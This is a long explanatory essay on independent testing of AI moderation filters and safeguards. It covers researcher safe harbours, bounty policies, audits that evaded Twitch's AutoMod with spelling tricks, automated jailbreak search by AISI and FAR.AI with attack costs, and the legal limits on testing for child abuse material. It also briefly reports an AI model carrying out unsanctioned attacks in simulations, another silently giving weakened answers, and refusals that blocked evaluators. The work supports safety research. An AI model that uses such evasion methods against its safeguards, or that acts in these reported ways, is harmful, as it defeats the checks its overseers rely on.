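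The second deterrent is the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. It isn't settled how this applies to someone who merely types an unusual request into a chatbot. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical protections on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues point out that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

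Testers could also face prosecution. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy may not protect someone who studies a moderation classifier. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Getting a chatbot to write racist abuse may show that its filter is weak without revealing a security flaw in the usual sense.

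The amount of research these risks prevent is hard to estimate. The account by Longpre and colleagues is based on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. The researchers they heard from sometimes chose milder subjects than they wanted, or showed their results only to a few close contacts. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. If this is typical, the deterrents affect which systems researchers test as well as how many tests they run, and the filters on closed commercial products get less independent scrutiny than they should.

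### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two voluntary commitments. Both would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including producing hateful or dangerous material. Safe harbours at the time mostly protected research into conventional security flaws, such as ways to break into other people's accounts.

The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue or threaten researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If somebody else sued a researcher, the company would say publicly that the research was done in good faith.

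The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, restore any it suspended by mistake, and offer a transparent appeal. It would also promise not to restrict research just because the results might be against its interests.

In return, researchers would have to stay within the agreed systems, avoid harming users or reading their data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues are therefore asking for a right to publish after the developer has had some time to respond.

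In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A promise not to sue good-faith researchers offers little protection if the company can decide afterwards that a researcher acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues call independent judgment of good faith the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. They want protection to depend on what a researcher did, which a court could examine later, rather than on who the researcher is. Abusers would gain nothing from such protection because they do not follow disclosure rules.

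Protecting testers from losing their accounts is harder than protecting them from lawsuits. A court has months to examine a tester's conduct, but a company has to decide within minutes whether to close an account that is attacking its filters, and a tester's messages look much like an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two approaches. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the institution's accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual and have an independent body help review appeals.

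Neither solution is complete. Universities would still be screening researchers, and Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might accept only a few partners or exclude the most critical ones. Researchers who appeal remain locked out while they wait. A company's legal promise also can't bind prosecutors, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide separate protection for tests that involve illegal content.

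### Who has adopted such terms

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Its bounty policy still included this protection in November 2025. The policy requires testers to keep vulnerabilities confidential until the security team releases them, which the team aims to do within 90 days. Although this is a target rather than a deadline, the policy is fairly close to what the proposal asked for.

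Cohere, another developer, was more permissive than most. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a version of the same argument, reports that Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed flaws properly. However, Cohere did not explicitly promise not to take legal action.

Bounty platforms can spread such terms faster than separate negotiations with each company. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith researchers from terms of service that would obstruct their work and promises not to sue or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. The statement covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a company that rents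 its moderation classifier cannot give researchers permission to attack it.

The statement provides most of the legal safe harbour but little of the technical one. It does not mention account suspensions or appeals, so a company could adopt it and still close a tester's account, arguably without breaking its commitment. It also gives researchers no explicit right to publish.

Adopting the AI safe harbour is optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes. Companies that adopt the AI version display a badge, but neither the launch announcement nor HackerOne's guide to the scheme, *Safe Harbor*, names any of them. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the terms, and the AI safe harbour entry is blank in the May 2026 records of its programmes.

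Anthropic's terms had changed little on the point that Longpre and colleagues cared about most. In May 2026, Anthropic still reserved "final and sole discretion" in its public bounty policy over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. HackerOne's guide advises against this and recommends that the two sides try to agree, then look to accepted practice if they can't. Anthropic also excluded jailbreaks from the bounty and asked researchers to report them by email instead, which leaves it unclear whether the promise not to sue covers people who find them. Two months later, Anthropic added a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which gives at least that kind a formal channel.

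### The developers' reply and the argument over secrecy

Developers have two main objections to open testing. The first is that attackers can copy a published method before anyone has fixed the flaw. Anthropic (2026), in a disclosure policy it has since closed, similarly justified coordinating publication as a way to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. The objection is stronger for a classifier than for most software. OpenAI's bounty policy describes model safety problems as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". If a repair takes months of research, early publication lets attackers use the method during that time. The second objection is that a test on a live platform may put hateful or fraudulent material in front of real people.

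The first objection justifies a delay, but it is a much weaker defence of a non-disclosure agreement that still applies after the developer has fixed the flaw, such as the one Anthropic's permanent jailbreak programme requires. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, although researchers must wait for its written confirmation and the policy sets no deadline. A company could argue that jailbreaks differ because an old one may help somebody build a new one, and that questions about biological weapons are sensitive in themselves. Both are good reasons to withhold the prompt, but weaker reasons to forbid a tester from saying that a filter failed, roughly how badly, and whether the developer responded.

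Permanent secrecy can also harm other operators. A technique that works against one classifier may work against several, but a tester bound by a broad confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn the others. Researchers who publish have little guidance on how much to reveal. Longpre et al. found that their colleagues disagreed about whether to release findings, methods or prompts.

### What uninvited testers found on social platforms

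Operators of social platforms have published very little about commissioned tests of their moderation classifiers, so most of the public evidence comes from outsiders they didn't invite. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the live video service Twitch. Streamers can turn AutoMod on for their own channels and choose how strict it is.

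The team chose Twitch partly because it could test there without exposing anybody to the test messages. It had looked among the 43 largest platforms that host users' content for one with configurable moderation tools, preferably based on machine learning, and a way to hide test messages from the public. It then created Twitch streams that only the researchers could see. One automated account sent messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third received notices saying which messages AutoMod had held back and why. Such notices are unusual. Outsiders who test a chatbot often can't tell whether the input filter, the model or the output filter stopped them.

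The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets of hateful and harmless text, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting. The rates for harmless messages in this table follow from Shukla and colleagues' accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real online comments | 19% | 9% |
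| DynaHate | Artificial examples written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Artificial examples, mostly of implied hate | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real examples of implied hate | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall, and up to 94% on the hardest dataset. It caught the largest share of hate on DynaHate, but its result there is arguably worse because it blocked harmless messages at the same rate as hateful ones. A block on that dataset was therefore no evidence that a message was hateful.

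AutoMod seems to have relied heavily on slurs. The team took 110 hateful comments without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. It also appeared to judge each message alone. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful comments whether the team sent only those or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

A filter that reacts to words in this way will also block harmless uses of those words. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering context when the intent is clear. The team picked 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because these sentences were built to contain trigger words, the 16% in the table is a better guide to harmless messages in general.

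Altered spelling was also very effective. AutoMod caught all 50 sensitive phrases in their normal form, but only 4% of them under some kinds of alteration. It still recognised a few of the most notorious slurs in nearly every variant.

The audit measured AutoMod and an earlier Twitch filter that removes some slurs, but a real channel may also have human moderators and its own list of banned words. The tests were in English, and the labels came from the datasets' creators, whose idea of hate may differ from Twitch's. Shukla and colleagues found that several general-purpose language models caught far more of the hate when given Twitch's guidelines. That shows better detection was possible, although a live chat filter must also be fast and cheap enough to check every message as it arrives.

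The study almost completely answers the developers' objection about exposure, because nobody outside the team saw the messages. It only partly answers their objection about copying. The team told Twitch about its findings before publishing, and argued that the spelling tricks were already well known and that a determined abuser would probably know them. Both points are reasonable, but an operator that has been warned may not have fixed the problem by the time the findings are published.

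The study also shows the problem with accounts. Twitch repeatedly banned the team's bots, probably because it took them for fraud, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. Twitch could hardly have told them apart from spammers, who do the same. The team admitted breaking the terms of service and relied on *Sandvig v. Barr*, but that 2020 US case concerned criminal liability, so it gave no protection against bans. An agreed research account would have saved both sides a lot of trouble.

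Outsiders can also test a live platform safely by using advertisements. Platforms review advertisements before showing them, so a tester can submit one, see the decision and withdraw it before it runs. The campaign group Global Witness did this in March 2022 with eight advertisements in Burmese that contained hate speech against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before publication.

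Eight advertisements is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be bad luck. If its decisions were independent, a review system that approved two-thirds of such advertisements would approve all eight only about 4% of the time. The test did not measure false positives. Withdrawing the advertisements protected users, but it left unknown whether a later check would have caught them. The advertisements used no special technique, so their approval showed that review in Burmese was weak and gave abusers little to copy.

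*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) avoided live platforms and tested 13 language models acting as moderators. Seven were leading commercial or open models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other six were small open models, three in their original form and three with extra training on real moderation data. The test material came from 5,002 Chinese texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. It covered illicit advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

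The success rate is the share of reworded texts that got past the moderator while a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning. Without the second condition, removing whatever made a text harmful would count as a success. After twelve rounds of adjustment to the moderator's responses, the success rate averaged 80.3% against the seven leading models, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Abuse was the hardest category to get through, at 62.5%, and pornography the easiest, at 91.7%. Against the small models the average was 91.2%, and the extra training made little difference.

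These rates are much higher than anything in the bounties on AI safeguards, but the two kinds of test are hardly comparable. Jian and colleagues used general-purpose models as moderators, without the specialised classifiers that guard Claude or ChatGPT. Their attacker received feedback every time and never lost an account. The measure also ignores false positives, so a moderator that blocked every message would get a perfect score. Another language model judged whether the meaning had survived. People checked a sample of its judgements and found that 83.8% of the texts it had counted as still harmful were. Most of its errors were harmful texts that it had counted as harmless, so the team regards the published rates as a lower bound.

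Most of the team works for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so these testers are outsiders only to the other companies whose models they attacked. Their study exposed no platform users to new harmful material. It guards less well against abusers copying its methods, because the team plans to release its data and code and found that rewordings developed against one model kept some of their effect against others. The original evasions were already in use on real platforms, which limits what abusers would learn from the texts, but an automated way to improve them could help an abuser more than any single example.

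### Inviting the public in

Twitter made an early attempt to invite such critics to test its software in 2021. Users had complained that its algorithm for cropping photo previews favoured white faces, and the company's own analysis had found some bias. That summer it published the code and, through HackerOne, offered prizes of up to $3,500 to anybody who could demonstrate further harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by generating variations of artificial faces and showing that the algorithm preferred those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out older and disabled people and treated English and Arabic text differently.

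Twitter could be open about the cropping algorithm more easily than about a moderation classifier, because it had already begun to abandon automatic cropping and nobody could use a bias in the algorithm to spread forbidden content. Still, the bounty showed that a company could publish a system, let entrants decide what counted as harm, and get useful findings for very little money. Such schemes also depend heavily on the company's goodwill. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team that had run the bounty.

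Letting entrants define the harm is close to what *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) recommends for AI models. The research institute Data & Society published the report with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. The report draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. Blili-Hamelin also co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal, so the two works are related.

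Singh and colleagues object that participants at the events could look for faults only in systems that companies had already built, and had no direct influence on those still in development. They think prompting a finished model to misbehave is useful but too narrow, because military and cybersecurity red teams also examine the organisation that built a system and the conditions in which people will use it. They want public testing to start from people's everyday experience of harm, and to happen early enough to change the design.

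Interviews and observation can show how such events work, but not whether members of the public find more flaws than hired experts do. For biological weapons they probably don't, since few people can tell whether an answer is dangerous. The case for public testing is better for hate speech and harassment, where the people affected often know things that the operator doesn't. Almost any gay or disabled streamer could have told AutoMod's designers that their filter might block people talking about themselves.

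## The case for testing by public bodies and independent evaluators

Testers paid by a developer can lose the work if they displease it, and outsiders who test without permission usually have to wait until the product is on sale. Some people therefore want testing by bodies that don't depend on the developer's money or goodwill but can still attack a filter before it is released. Government institutes are the obvious candidates, since taxpayers fund them and governments are used to handling dangerous information. Independent non-profits can do some of this work, but with less access.

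### What early access includes

An evaluator who has only the finished product can see whether a message got through the filter, but often can't tell why. Early access lets the evaluator test the filter before release, when the developer can still postpone the launch if the evaluator finds a serious flaw.

The evaluator also needs the same model with its filter switched off. If a chatbot gives a vague answer to a question about a pathogen, an evaluator without the unfiltered copy can't tell whether the filter blocked the details or the model couldn't provide them. Sharma and colleagues, working inside Anthropic, had such a copy and used its answers to decide how much detail counted as a success. Someone on the developer's staff also has to explain how the safeguards fit together, and all this has to happen early enough for the developer to fix any flaws the evaluator finds.

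Anthropic promised much of this to the US government in June 2026. When a new model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, designated agencies will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators. The agencies can also test any new safeguards the company builds after a serious jailbreak. Anthropic didn't specify a minimum period of access or say whether the agencies will get the model with its safeguards off, though a test of dangerous capabilities would be of little use otherwise.

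An executive order that President Trump signed the same month asks developers to hand over new models 30 days before general release, according to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Experts can probably find a serious flaw in that time, but the developer also has to fix it, and the evaluator has to retest the model, within the same 30 days.

Anthropic also offered the government a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. This is useful to evaluators, but it brings back some of the dependence on the developer that public testing was supposed to avoid.

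### What the two government institutes do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI reports that its biosecurity red teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safeguards end to end and revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes how the institute's red team responded when one model refused a dangerous request. The team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions and prompts until the model gave detailed instructions for making a lethal mixture. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

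Xander Davies, who leads the team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every system it tested had eventually failed, but that the effort required varied greatly. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Computer Weekly reports a similar rise, from minutes to several hours, in AISI's published figures for the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

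Davies found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance, so he attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The ten-minute figure is more worrying for ordinary content moderation, because it suggests that developers have strengthened their safeguards against weapons-related misuse far more than their other safeguards.

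AISI also develops new attacks, and in February 2026 it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says can generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Few outside testers could build such a tool, and a public body has no commercial reason to play down what it finds.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. By the end of June 2026 it had tested two versions of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained the second version while US export controls kept the model off the market. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree with the company's description of the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong". But it doesn't say how long the researchers had, how many attacks they tried or what they would have counted as a failure, so outsiders can learn very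 little from the praise.

### Goodwill, staff and secrecy

Both institutes still depend on the developers' cooperation. AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and early access under the American order is also voluntary. A company that dislikes one result could decline the next test. Anthropic wants regulation to apply the same rules to every leading developer, which would at least stop the less willing ones from staying out. The informal help that a cooperative company's engineers give would be harder to require by law.

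Critics also doubt that public bodies have enough people. AISI's red team has published work on models that act against their users' intentions and on corrupted training data. In September 2026, AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. This work competes with filter testing for the same specialists. In the United States, the June order divided testing among several national security organisations instead of giving CAISI the central role, which may bring in more staff or spread a few experts over more agencies.

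Automation partly solves the staffing problem, since software can send prompts through the night. AISI also publishes evaluation tools that other governments and companies use, so it doesn't have to run every test itself.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The public can't learn from "dozens of vulnerabilities" which products were weak or how serious the flaws were. AISI also counted 62,000 vulnerabilities in an exercise on AI agents with the security firm Grey Swan, but that figure can't be compared with the dozens found in biosecurity filters without the number of attempts behind each. The institutes can reply that developers wouldn't share unreleased systems with a tester who published everything. But an institute could keep the method secret and still name the model and say how long the attack took.

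### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published that kind of comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces (APIs). They estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak.

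The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from publications, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. It drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red teamer put together the other 500. The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

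Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it succeeded on at least four. The remaining attacks had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before the team ran them on all 72. Automated graders checked that each answer complied with the request, stayed relevant and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. The team wrote the checklists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, which may be able to provide more or less information on a subject than the models under test.

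| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok in at least one domain, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any particular model.

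The $58 and $278 are simple averages, which the team got by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This is a little misleading, because an attacker needs only one, and ten variants of a single trick don't give ten separate chances. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable:

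cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success

They raise the result if the successful combinations closely resemble one another. The attacker makes eight attempts with each combination, and 95 more with each one that passes. If an attempt costs 2 cents and 5% of combinations pass, the average combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts and costs 25.5 cents. If one combination in 200 is universal, the attacker can expect to spend about $51 to find one.

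By this method, jailbreaking Grok cost $102 to $206 in each domain where it failed, and jailbreaking Gemini cost $307 to $581. The claim that both could be jailbroken for "under $300" therefore holds only for the simpler average. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either model. FAR.AI nevertheless wrote in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that drew out harmful information in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this, because the $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one domain.

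The figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed, and the team converts this into a minimum average cost. The limit depends heavily on how many attacks the team tried. It is the same for both models, so it can't show which is stronger. A lucky attacker could pay less than the average.

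The automated graders' mistakes probably made the models look safer than they were. People checked 600 answers and agreed with the automated verdict on 86% of them. The team then re-examined only the disagreements, which could only raise the agreement rate, and it rose to 89%. After this review, the graders were found to have counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those error rates held evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the threshold for a universal jailbreak.

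In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that worked every time might score only 67%. That may partly explain why biology looked so secure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's attacks passed the test in biology against the earlier Grok 4.3. None did so against Grok 4.5, although the newer model was at least as weak as its predecessor in the other four domains. A developer that reported only on biology could have presented this as progress.

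Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker, and the prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software. They also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them at this scale would cost too much. The ranking doesn't account for false positives either.

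Even so, grading errors are unlikely to explain differences as large as 385 to zero. The two companies whose models withstood the attacks are also the two that AISI names as partners in its safeguard work. Testing by the institute may have helped them, or companies that care about safeguards may be more willing to invite testers. FAR.AI gave the developers a full version of its report before publication and left operational details out of the public version. This answers part of the case for secrecy, at least for attacks whose components are already public.

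### Evaluators who could not fully test Claude Fable 5

FAR.AI was interested in refusals, but they hindered organisations that wanted to measure what Fable 5 could do. When the model launched in June 2026, its classifiers flagged prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

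DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators handled problems in testing Fable 5. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before launch, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks, and it included those answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with help from Opus 4.8 and 56% if refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

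The rerouting can also mislead people testing the filter. They may think a harmful answer came from Fable 5 when it came from Opus 4.8, which has different safeguards, though they can check the logs to find out. Hidden restrictions are worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI research without telling the user, and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Testers who received such an answer could easily have mistaken it for the model's best. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

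Anthropic can reasonably defend the rerouting itself, because a filter that let through anyone who claimed to be an evaluator would also let through attackers, and the combined score describes what a paying customer gets. But neither score measures what an attacker would gain by getting past the filter. An evaluator needs the unfiltered model to measure that, and Anthropic's June pledge of early access covers only government partners. Artificial Analysis had early access, but only with the filter in place.

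Results also go out of date when a developer adjusts the filter. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filter, so the clean result in biology doesn't apply to the current version.

### Child sexual abuse material

For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), early access doesn't solve the problem, because the ban on making or possessing it applies to testers too. AISI says most companies have therefore had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

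In November 2025 the UK government proposed a testing exception in its Crime and Policing Bill. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that an earlier draft had already allowed ministers to authorise tests for CSAM. The new version also covered other material connected with child abuse, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. He argued that developers couldn't otherwise find out when their safeguards failed.

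Under the procedure in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers must first write regulations and get Parliament's approval for the draft. They can then authorise particular testers without a parliamentary vote on each one. Authorised testers have a defence if their work would otherwise be one of the listed offences. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and AISI is helping the Home Office design the conditions.

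The memorandum defines permitted testing as finding out whether a technology could create prohibited material or help someone create it. This clearly covers testing an image generator and its safeguards, but it doesn't seem to cover a social platform testing whether its moderation classifier would catch an illegal image in a user's post.

The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, but this didn't by itself authorise anyone to start testing. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the defence as a power for ministers to permit relevant organisations to hold and test such models, and names no authorised tester. A July guide from the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act*, warns that parts of the Act still depend on further regulations. Until ministers have made the regulations and authorised a tester, the old prohibition applies. The Act also makes possessing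 an AI model adapted to produce CSAM an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, so researchers will need permission to study one too.

Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. The defence permits tests, but developers can still choose not to run them. A separate power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend online safety duties, including risk assessment, to AI services. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put forward draft regulations by then.

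US federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess CSAM. In its guidance *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Technology Coalition, an industry body, asks policymakers to create a legal environment that allows clearly defined testing. This suggests that American companies don't yet have an exemption they can rely on.

The Technology Coalition advises companies to test with lawful substitutes or closely related scenarios, and to have child safety and legal experts decide which are suitable. It accepts that this limits what a test can reveal. A filter might block every lawful substitute and still miss the illegal material, and a company has no legal way to check.

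A lawful test can also produce an illegal image by accident. The Technology Coalition tells companies to agree on a procedure beforehand and to report such images to the relevant authority, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It has written a standard form that marks the report as the result of a test, so that the police don't look for a suspect or a victim. It also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a much higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million, and because a company that expects to be punished for a high count has a reason to test less.

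## Whether a clean test shows that a filter is safe

A test that finds no failures is as hard to interpret as one that finds 500. Developers often announce that outsiders attacked a filter for many hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and offer this as a reason to trust the product. Sceptics agree that such tests find flaws, but they doubt that a clean test, in which nobody finds the flaw the sponsor was looking for, is much evidence that the filter is safe.

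### The sceptics' case

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater reassures people without making them much safer. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six red-teaming exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and various models at the hacker conference DEF CON.

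The exercises had little in common. Some sponsors ran a single round of testing, while others used the first results to decide where to look next. Some asked testers to investigate a specific danger, such as a risk to national security, and others asked for anything "harmful". Crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers had experts test for six or seven months before release. Testers short of time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so the harder kinds may have gone untested. The attacker's assumed abilities also varied between research papers. In some, the attacker could only type prompts, and in others they could search for attacks by computer or tamper with the model's training data.

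If all of this counts as red teaming, "no bypass found" could mean that a crowdworker spent half an hour looking for one or that specialists spent six months.

Feffer and colleagues are just as critical of what happened after the tests. All six exercises turned up problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half of the developers published examples of what the testers had found, and none gave the full cost. Developers often described their repairs too vaguely for an outsider to tell whether the repairs had worked. The team warns that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the test as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. Conflicting interests may keep staff testers from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and outside testers who do recommend it usually cannot enforce it.

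If a company would have released the model whatever the testers found, the fact that it held a test is no evidence that the model is safe. Only the detailed results could be evidence of that, and companies often leave those out.

Practitioners share some of these doubts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls the practice a small part of the tools AI safety needs and says current work focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's red team, which had tested over 100 products, acknowledges in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that there is "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current efforts work.

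The evidence from Feffer and colleagues is limited because they found their six cases through public reports and news stories, and they concede that companies may do more than they disclose. They don't want to abolish adversarial testing, since in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some tests have since become much more precise. Anthropic, for example, published the number of testers, the estimated hours, the number of questions and the pass mark for its 2024 bounty.

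Definitions of the central term, "universal jailbreak", still vary. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten questions. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, it had to get answers to all five with a single unflagged prompt, while FAR.AI's leaderboard required answers to only 75% of the requests in one domain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines the term as any prompt, script or harness (a program that runs the model) that lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". An attack that worked on 80% of the requests in a domain would be universal for FAR.AI but would miss the top prize in either company's bounty. Two developers can therefore both report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, even when one filter is much weaker than the other.

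### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the sponsor has defined success clearly and nobody achieves it. Elementary statistics can then show how much the result rules out. Anthropic's 2024 bounty had 183 active testers, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. If each tester had the same chance *p* of finding one, and they worked independently, the chance that all of them would fail is

(1 − *p*)^183

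When *p* is 1.6%, this comes to about 5%. If *p* were any larger, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance, so 1.6% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of testers is a quick way to get nearly the same answer.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result reasonably well, and the true rate could be zero. But the test can't exclude a rate of 1.6%, which would mean about 160 successes among 10,000 attackers. Even if one person in 200 could break the filter, 183 people chosen at random would all fail about 40% of the time, giving a clean result.

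For the most dangerous content, even one success may be too many, because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can share it. Suppose a developer wanted to show that the chance of anyone among 10,000 attackers succeeding is less than 5%. Each attacker's chance would have to be below about 5 in a million, and showing that with 95% confidence would require a clean test with nearly 600,000 testers. A bounty is unlikely to recruit that many, so a claim this strong has to rest on something else, such as monitoring that catches the attackers who get through.

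### How attackers differ from testers

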